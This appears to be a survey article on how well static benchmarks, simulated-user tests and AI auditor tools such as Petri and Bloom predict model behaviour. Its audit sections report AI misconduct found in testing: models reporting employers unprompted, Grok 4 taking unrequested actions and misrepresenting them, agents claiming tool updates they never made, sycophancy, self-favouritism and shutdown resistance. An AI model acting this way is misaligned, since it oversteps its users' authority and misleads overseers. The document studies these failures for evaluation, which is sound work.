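Users' favourite system was a simple pipeline in which one program transcribed the speech and a small text model, Llama 3 8B, answered it. At least one audio model beat this pipeline on every type of benchmark task. But people mostly asked ordinary questions, such as what a galaxy is, and the reasons they gave most often for their votes were how detailed and helpful the reply was.

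The study is therefore strong evidence that these benchmarks tested the wrong skills, but weak evidence that only interactive tests can predict users' preferences. Each vote concerned a single reply, so a fixed set of ordinary spoken questions might have predicted the votes well. The researchers also chose the six systems for their high benchmark scores, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations.

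The evidence from programming is also mixed. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks ten models by the code suggestions that programmers choose while they work. It reports rank correlations of 0.1 or less with most static coding benchmarks, but 0.62 with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena. *BigCodeArena* (2025), where users can run the code before they vote, reports correlations of 0.43 with the static benchmark BigCodeBench and 0.68 with the same Chatbot Arena votes. In both studies, Chatbot Arena votes predicted users' choices better than test scores did.

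HALIE's crossword players showed that preferences can differ from results. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) directly measured the productivity of 243 programmers who worked with models of different strengths. It found that a larger gap in benchmark scores did not necessarily mean a proportionately larger gap in productivity.

### Current leaderboards

Few studies from 2026 compare current static leaderboards with interactive ones, and those that do are small. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with four other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with LMArena (the new name for Chatbot Arena), 0.40 with the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the expert questions of HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. This order is consistent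 with the idea that tests resembling conversation predict conversational results better. But two unrelated rankings of five models would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, and the paper treats the figures as descriptive.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a leaderboard by its predictive validity, the correlation between its ranking and the ranking on new tasks. The paper cites a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. For planning, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, although scores fell by 11.3 points on average. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45. Thirteen teams are too few to show that the public ranking was useless, but the result gives no reason to rely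 on it. Both rankings came from agent tasks, so interactive leaderboards can also fail to predict results on new tasks.

### The same request alone and in a conversation

*TurnWise* gives the most favourable recent result for fixed-task scores. It takes single requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and adds related questions with prewritten answers before each one. The final request makes sense without this history. A judge model compares the tested model's reply with GPT-4's reply to the request alone, and the score is how often the tested model wins.

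Including the conversation history lowered the ten models' win rates by about 2 points on average and by 8 at most, and the rank correlation between win rates with and without it was 0.98. The single-message score therefore predicted both the models' ranking and their approximate win rates in conversation.

The judge also compared each model's reply in conversation with the same model's reply to the request alone. The reply in conversation won less than half the time for every model except the mid-ranked Qwen 3 8B, for which it won 53% of the time. For GPT-5 Chat, which had the highest single-message score, it won 40% of the time. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between this win rate and the single-message score was only about 0.4. A strong model can therefore still give better replies than a weak one even though conversation makes its replies worse, and its benchmark score does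 not reliably predict how much worse they get.

The design of *TurnWise* makes its results easier to predict from fixed-task scores, because no user responds to the model's answers and the model needs nothing from the earlier turns. Models' scores drop far more when the user gives the task in pieces, as in the sharding experiments.

### Are later questions simply harder?

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *THREADMED-QA*, found a larger drop in scores. They used 238 conversations between patients and verified medical professionals on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five models answered the patients' questions in order, with their own earlier replies in the conversation history. A judge model compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

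To find out why scores fell, the researchers repeated the test with the physicians' replies in the history instead of the model's own.

| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, physician's replies in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

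Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the drop occurs because the later questions are harder. Correct replies in the history helped Claude Haiku slightly and made GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama worse. If the models' own mistakes had caused the drop, correct replies should have restored most of the lost points.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure difficulty directly. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the swap also removed explanations that the model could have built on. The patients were also responding to the physician, so their follow-ups may not fit what the model had said. Rewriting each follow-up as a complete first question would be a better test.

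GPT-5's 16-point fall shows that a score on opening questions can overstate how well a model handles the questions that follow, but it is not good evidence that conversation itself makes GPT-5 worse at medicine. The ranking was more stable than the scores, and only Claude Haiku and GPT-4o changed places. But GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to 9.

### Failures that a hint can fix

Static scores can also be too low, because a user can point out a mistake and let the model try again. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (AAAI 2026), using 55 tasks with several requirements each. A language model acting as an interviewer could see a reference solution and gave the tested model short hints about the requirements it had failed.

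With hints from GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini went from meeting 50.6% of the requirements to 58.9% and moved from third place to first among five models. GPT-4o mini rose from 46.8% to 54.0%, and o3-mini barely changed. But GPT-4.1 mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6% when it was the model being tested, and GPT-3.5 fell from 35.5% to 6.6%, partly because it often failed to write out the complete program again.

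The paper suggests that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" what models can do. The results for o4-mini and GPT-4o mini fit that claim, but the average across the whole group fell. The clearest gains came on requirements about datasets and software set-up. In one case, the hint gave the exact name of a collection of Amazon reviews that the program had to load. A real user might well know such a detail, and a model that fails only for lack of it is more useful than its static score suggests. But few users have a reference solution to consult, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary work.

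### What the scores can and cannot predict

Fixed-task scores are worst at predicting what kind of failure will occur. In the study of Llama 2 models, ratings for safety and for resisting harmful or dishonest requests fell as most benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may more easily behave unsafely or comply with such requests, although four models are too few to settle the question.

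Even a multi-turn score doesn't cover every kind of failure. *Hy-MultiTurn* ranks 22 models on six conversational skills, and its ranking for keeping track of changing requirements correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for four of the other skills. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tests whether a model can guide a simulated person through practical tasks, and even the strongest model helped complete fewer than half. Models that were good at other parts of the job were little help if they could not explain their plan in clear steps, a skill that question-answering benchmarks do not test.

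The evidence supports only one of the three claims, the one about ranking, and mainly for models whose scores are far apart. The level of interactive performance can be much lower or somewhat higher than the fixed-task score, depending on the task and on what the user contributes. ChatBench's moderate correlations for individual questions are further evidence that fixed-task scores don't reliably predict this level. A buyer can reasonably use fixed-task scores to rule out weak models, but choosing among the rest requires a test that resembles the intended use.

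## Tests with simulated users

ChatBench needed 650 paid participants to compare two chatbots. A simulated user is far cheaper, at about six cents per task in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The saving is useful only if the tested model does about as well with the simulated user as with people.

### What goes into a simulated user

Most simulated users are language models that follow a written brief. A full brief contains a goal, private facts that the tested model has to ask for, a manner of speaking, rules for what to reveal, and a condition for stopping. The brief in the sharding experiments had most of these but gave the simulated user no personality.

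*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. In one task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who lives in postcode 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The simulator's instructions end, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." When she has nothing more to ask, the simulator prints a stop marker to end the conversation.

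The brief fixes the facts but not the wording, so each run produces a different conversation. Some tests control more tightly what the user reveals. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated bank customers if-then rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

In *τ²-Bench*, the simulated user also has tools. The agent helps a customer with a faulty phone, and the customer can check the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. These tools act on a simulated phone, so the language model playing the customer doesn't have to invent what the screen shows.

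Barres and colleagues also gave some customers a persona, such as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones or a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the persona does not produce an average user. But each persona had a different random set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

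### τ-bench step by step

In the retail part of *τ-bench*, the agent has 15 tools, a written policy and indirect access to a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Mei Davis's task should go roughly like this:

1. The simulated customer makes her request.
2. The agent identifies her and uses its tools to look up her order. She cannot see these steps.
3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her that she must choose. Returning the bottle saves $54.04, and the exchanges save $41.64.
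4. She chooses the return, and the agent calls the return tool, which changes the database.
5. She prints the stop marker, and a program scores the result.

The score is a product of two parts, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first part of the score is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can take any course, and scoring it requires no judge model. However, the researchers had to word every brief so that only one final database could be correct. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities.

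The final database doesn't show every policy violation. An agent that returns the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but can still score 1.

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Removing the written policy lowered its success rate by only 4.4 points in retail, where common sense is often enough, but by 22.4 points in the airline tasks, where the baggage and refund rules are harder to guess.

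### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday is a problem for a company, even if its average is good. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

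C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and k is 2. There are 28 possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in 15 of them, so the estimate is 15/28, or about 54%. Squaring the success rate would give 56%, which is slightly too high because it allows the same successful run to count as both attempts.

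Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Pass@k is sensible when a program can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets one attempt.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2% (0.61⁸). It must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which the 61% average does not show.

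### Why ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

Estimating pass^k requires running the same task several times, but these repeated runs provide less evidence of an agent's general ability than the same number of runs on different tasks would. If Mei Davis's task is easy for an agent, ten successes at it reveal little more about that general ability than one does.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. At 0, two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of two different ones. At 1, every run of a scenario has the same result. With m runs of each scenario and N conversations in total, the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information is:

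N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 scenarios with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1,000/5.5, or about 182 independent conversations. If the agent succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, whereas treating all 1,000 conversations as independent would give about 3. Even an unlimited number of runs of the same 100 scenarios would be worth only 200 independent conversations. Writing more scenarios is better, as the table shows for the same correlation.

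| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

This correction applies when someone wants to know how an agent will do on new requests. If only the 100 scenarios matter, every extra run helps. Comparing two agents on the same scenarios also reduces the problem, since a hard scenario is usually hard for both.

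### Newer versions and their scores

*τ²-Bench* added the telephone tasks and a way to tell whether an agent has trouble solving the problem or working with the user. In one condition, the agent controls the customer's phone itself and works from a written summary of the fault. In the normal condition, it has to guide the customer through the same repairs. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower, losses that a test of the agent working alone would have missed.

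By October 2026 the best models had nearly solved the telephone tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and replaced American names, airports and prices with Japanese ones. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score on this version, with 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on retail tasks and 99.4% on telephone tasks.

Yano and colleagues also found a scoring error in the English original. When an agent repeatedly gave an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated this as a technical fault and left the conversation out of the average. The table shows English success rates before and after they counted such conversations as failures.

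| Model | Airline | Retail | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 88.9 | 99.7 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 → 74.0 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 96.5 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 50.9 | 98.7 → 52.0 |

Under the old scoring, the smallest of these models had the highest airline score even though it ended half of its airline conversations with an empty reply.

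About a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were also faulty. In some, the brief didn't specify which payment card to use, so the agent could match the expected database only by luck. On the six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in English and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, it scored 95.1% in English. Much of its shortfall on the English airline tasks therefore came from faults in the tasks.

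Harder versions have replaced the ones that models have nearly solved. The bank agents in *τ-Knowledge* must search about 700 documents to find the rules, and even to learn which tools they have. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best single-attempt result, 25.5%, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so searching was not the only difficulty. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) moves the tasks to spoken conversation in several languages and includes a checklist for auditing the simulated caller.

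### When the model has to ask

A customer in *τ-bench* states a request, and the agent then asks for details. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the skill of asking questions on its own. Each of its 46 puzzles describes a strange event, and the model has to work out the hidden explanation. The model has 20 rounds, and in each one it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose an answer. A judge model that knows the explanation replies to questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

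None of the six tested models solved any puzzle from the description alone, partly because the researchers had selected puzzles that a reader could not solve without asking questions. With 20 rounds of questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. The test had only 46 puzzles, so the gap between first and second place is six puzzles. More rounds helped models that asked useful questions. Gemini 3 Flash had solved 17.4% with five rounds, while Qwen3-max and Kimi K2 gained little from extra rounds.

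Yue and colleagues also tested models on 52 hard mathematics problems, letting them ask the judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9%. They compare this with several separate attempts using about the same amount of text, and conclude that repeated attempts underestimate models' ability. The comparison is unfair because the judge has a full solution, so each reply gives the model information it doesn't get when it works alone. The result shows that models can use a good checker, which is a different skill from solving the problem unaided.

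Scores also depend on which models act as judges. In a third task, models build a web page from an incomplete description and ask yes-or-no questions about what to change so that it matches a hidden target page. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57.2 with one set of judge models and 31.3 with another, although the ranking of the four models compared stayed the same.

The test measures whether a model can find missing information when the judges always answer truthfully and in one word. The judges don't simulate a user's wishes, moods or misunderstandings.

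### How people differ from simulated users

Two studies from 2026 repeated *τ-bench* with people in place of the simulated user. For the larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The researchers then repeated the tasks with the same agent, using 31 language models as simulated users.

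The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". Later, when asked which order it was, the person typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o answered the first request in full sentences, giving the name and postcode and adding that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o needed three.

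People were also less patient than simulated users. In an airline task where the agent had trouble finding the right booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip. This is only one example, and the study's figures on patience are rougher than its other figures because they count words such as "unacceptable" or "instead" in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

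*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference in politeness, with polite expressions in 39.2% of the simulated user's messages and 19.9% of people's. But the number of turns and the length of messages differed little. How unrealistic a simulated user is evidently depends on the model that plays it and on the people it is compared with.

### How much the success rate changes

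In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with the four simulators trained specially to imitate people. Those four followed their briefs poorly, which probably explains the lower rate. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

The human figure may be too high. The researchers used a language model to remove conversations in which people had not followed the instructions properly, and some real customers would fail that check.

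When Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the user moved its retail success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gap that large could change how two agents compare if their developers used different simulators.

For the comparison with people, they chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks that GPT-4o had never solved in five runs with a simulated user to tasks it had solved every time. The average over these tasks with the simulator was therefore 50%. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close. To see whether the levels matched as well as the average, the researchers calculated an expected calibration error:

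ECE = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 points. Conversations with people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

Chance probably explains part of the first difference. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so the agent would have solved some of the "impossible" tasks in a new round of simulation too. Chance can't easily explain the second difference. The agent averaged 67.8% over all retail tasks with this simulator, so a new round would more likely have raised its success rate on the 60% tasks than lowered it to 39%.

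The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke AAVE. These differences can't be seen in a single simulated success rate.

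#### Would the ranking of agents change?

Neither study can answer this, because each tested only one agent with people. Simulated users may help some agents more than others. For example, one agent might be good at asking for missing details, while another relies on what the customer volunteers. Both could score 78% with a simulated user who volunteers everything, but with people the first might score 70% and the second 57%.

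### When the simulated user makes the mistake

If the simulator playing Mei Davis departed from its instructions and asked to keep the water bottle, an agent that complied would leave the database in the wrong state and score 0. Barres and colleagues had annotators look for such simulator errors in *τ²-Bench* conversations where GPT-4.1 played both agent and user.

| Tasks | Conversations with any simulator error | With an error that prevents success |
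|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone | 16% | 6% |

With that simulator, even a perfect agent would have failed about one in eight airline tasks. The simulated customers in the telephone tasks made fewer errors, probably because their tools limit what they can do and let them check what the phone shows.

In *J-tau*, simulator errors were common enough to affect a comparison between two leading open models. GLM-5.2 simulated the user in 342 retail conversations per model, and Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge what caused each failure.

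| Agent | Success | Agent to blame | Simulated user to blame | Test to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

Qwen's official score is higher than GLM's, at 85.1% to 81.6%. If we leave out the failures that were not the agent's fault, GLM leads by 92.4% to 90.9%. Neither ranking is certain. A single language model judged who was at fault, and an agent that explains things badly may cause the customer's mistakes. But the model attributed more than half of GLM's recorded failures to the simulated customer.

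A simulator's mistake can also help the agent, for instance by revealing a fact the agent should have asked for. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, therefore labels serious simulator errors by whether they helped or hindered the agent.

Simulated users should still make some mistakes, because people make them too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the user alone in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Yao and colleagues argue that agents should be able to handle users who misunderstand the rules or fail to check a suggestion, which is reasonable when real customers make the same mistakes. But we learn little about the agent when a simulated customer forgets what they came for or starts acting as the shop assistant.

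The final database is also an imperfect measure of success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They couldn't see the database, so some may have believed an agent that had done the wrong thing. Others may have reached an acceptable result that the test was not written to accept.

### Training a simulator on human conversations

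In a test by Zhou and colleagues, telling the simulator to behave more like a person made it worse at predicting the agent's success with people. On 50 tasks, they prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and object to mistakes. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%.

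Chang and colleagues instead trained a version of GPT-4o to simulate users for ChatBench. The simulator first reads a multiple-choice question and writes the user's opening message. After each reply from the chatbot, it either writes another message or gives a final answer. A conversation in which a person sent k messages provides k + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer.

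They trained the simulator on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159, simulating ten conversations per question. The table shows how well each method's accuracy on individual questions correlated with the accuracy of real people using the chatbot.

| Method | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama-3.1-8B as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
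| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 and 26 points. The untrained simulator did worse than testing the chatbot alone, because it rarely made human mistakes and so predicted perfect scores on too many questions. The trained simulator improved the correlation over testing the chatbot alone by 14 points for GPT-4o but only 4 for Llama.

The test questions were new, but the people came from the same study and used the same two chatbots. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the simulator would predict how people do with a chatbot outside the study, which a developer with a new model needs to know.

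### What a simulator has to match

A validated simulator would have to agree with people on several things:

- behaviour, including how much users reveal at once, how they react to errors and how much they differ from one another
- success rates on individual tasks as well as on average
- the order of the tested agents, and roughly the size of the gaps between them
- the causes of failure
- results for different groups of users

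Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. With the new prompt, GPT-5 mini's politeness came closer to people's, but its predictions got worse. Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, which is a fairer target than 100. Generally stronger models were not reliably better at playing users, so switching to a newer model will not necessarily improve a simulator.

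Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it. Developers can then compare many agents in simulation and have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with some of those agents. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated ranking is not a reliable way to choose between them.

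## Tests in which an AI auditor leads the conversation

An auditor model tests for a particular behaviour, whereas a test with a simulated customer such as Mei Davis measures whether the agent completes the customer's task. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the auditor invents a situation that might bring it out. The auditor then plays the user over many turns, adapting its messages to the replies. If one approach doesn't bring out the behaviour, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript.

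The auditor also controls more of the conversation than a simulated customer does. It writes the tested model's system prompt and makes up the results of any tool calls the model makes.

Anthropic released a free tool of this kind, Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), in October 2025. Petri searches widely for failures, while Bloom, which followed in December, measures how often one chosen behaviour appears across many scenarios. Anthropic has since integrated the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the transfer to May 2026.

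### From an instruction to a score

A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model flatters people about weak business plans. The instruction might tell the auditor to play someone who is proud of a plan for a café that can't pay its rent. The audit could then go like this:

1. The auditor works out the details. The café will sell 40 coffees a day and make $3 on each, which is $3,600 in a 30-day month. The rent is $6,000.
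2. It gives the tested model an ordinary system prompt and sends a first message, in which the user lists these figures and asks for help choosing a name.
3. The tested model suggests names but points out that the café would lose $2,400 a month before paying any staff.
4. The auditor goes back to the start. This time the user mentions the figures in passing, says the whole family is excited and asks for help with a letter of resignation.
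5. The tested model calls the plan inspiring and writes the letter.
6. The judge reads both branches and scores sycophancy from 1 to 10. It might give a 6, with a written reason that cites particular messages.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the same steps for a user near the start of a manic episode who wants to spend all their savings on a trip. When the auditor returns to an earlier point in the conversation, the tested model's history no longer includes the abandoned branch. The auditor still has a record of that branch and can compare it with the new one. In the invented example, a test with one fixed prompt might have recorded only the sensible reply in step 3.

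*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with four stages. A model first reads a description of the behaviour and works out what to look for. It then writes many scenarios, which for flattery might include the café, a first novel and a wedding speech. An auditor plays out each scenario, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

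*Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, lists more than 20 ready-made behaviours to test for, including flattery. Conversations last up to 15 turns, and the auditor can't go back to an earlier turn unless the researcher switches that option on. Bloom can write new scenarios each time, so a result is hard to interpret without the description, examples and models used to produce it.

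### What the audits have found

Petri's first release included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overall misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others scored 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic also found that models acting as office assistants sometimes tried to report their employer for wrongdoing, even when the supposed offence was putting sugar in candy. When the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time, they found that models reported much less often if the system prompt gave them less freedom to act on their own.

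Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every instruction, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. That failure requires at least two turns, because the model gives the false account when asked about what it has just done.

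The current version has over 170 seed instructions, 38 scored dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusional users and resistance to being shut down. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To check that Bloom measures what it should, they gave Claude models ten secret quirks through the system prompt, such as growing more excited as a conversation goes on. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

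Developers also publish audit results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's internal audit is larger than Petri. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the audit used about 1,150 scenarios, 2,300 sessions and roughly 30 dimensions. The model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had the best results so far, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. When scores are this close to 1, a few mistaken judgments can change which model looks better.

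### How reliable is the judge?

Several of the sycophancy tests described earlier score each reply separately, which shows when a model gives in. But a judge that saw only the letter of resignation would find nothing wrong with it, because the rent appears in an earlier message. Petri's and Bloom's judges read the whole conversation and give one score per dimension. A score of 6 could therefore mean one serious lapse or mild flattery throughout, and a model has more chances to lapse in a longer conversation. Petri numbers the messages so readers can look up the ones the judge cites.

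The score also depends on the judge's rubric, its written definition of each dimension. If a rubric defined flattery simply as praise, the judge might penalise a reply that praises the café's location and then explains the loss. A better rubric would define flattery as praising the plan without mentioning a serious problem in the user's own figures. *Scorer*, safety-research's documentation for an earlier version of Petri, advises researchers to test new rubrics by reading a sample of transcripts alongside their scores.

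Some dimensions measure the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario or got stuck repeating itself. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends checking these first, because a low sycophancy score means nothing if the conversation never reached the business plan. It also recommends comparing models under the same rubric instead of relying on absolute scores.

#### Agreement with people

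Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

A high rank correlation doesn't show that the scores match. A judge that always scored conversations 2 points higher than people did would rank them in the same order, but Bloom would count conversations that people scored 5 or 6 as failures. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most often on the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. Some involved transcripts full of technical jargon, and others involved borderline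 behaviour.

The researchers also had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably for some behaviours. A judge can make the same mistake five times, so consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate.

#### Favouritism towards related models

In Bloom's comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and scored the results, although some of the tested models were also Claude models. One of the four behaviours tested was a model's tendency to favour itself. The model had to choose the best of several options, such as research abstracts of similar quality, one of which carried its name. Of four Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned longer, mainly because it noticed the conflict of interest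 and declined to judge its own option.

Those options were labelled, so the results don't show how much a Claude judge favours an unlabelled transcript from another Claude model. *Petri 2.0* reduces the risk by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This limits the influence of any one company's model but can't remove a bias that all three share. Researchers can also have a different judge rescore saved transcripts, which shows how much of a result depends on the judge. In one of the sycophancy tests described earlier, changing the grader more than halved the number of failures.

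#### Long transcripts

A Petri judge may have to read 30 turns and the branches the auditor abandoned, so it has many chances to miss something. The Bloom study's correlation of 0.86 combines 40 transcripts of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether agreement falls as transcripts get longer.

For some failures, a program can check the log instead. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested AI agents in 470 runs of 50 turns each and separated failures that a log can prove from those that depend on a judge's opinion. Some agents said they had updated a record when they had never called the tool for doing so. A program can detect this equally easily however late in the conversation it happens, but it still takes a judge to decide whether praise for a café was flattery. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software, but the distinction is still useful.

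### When the behaviour is rare

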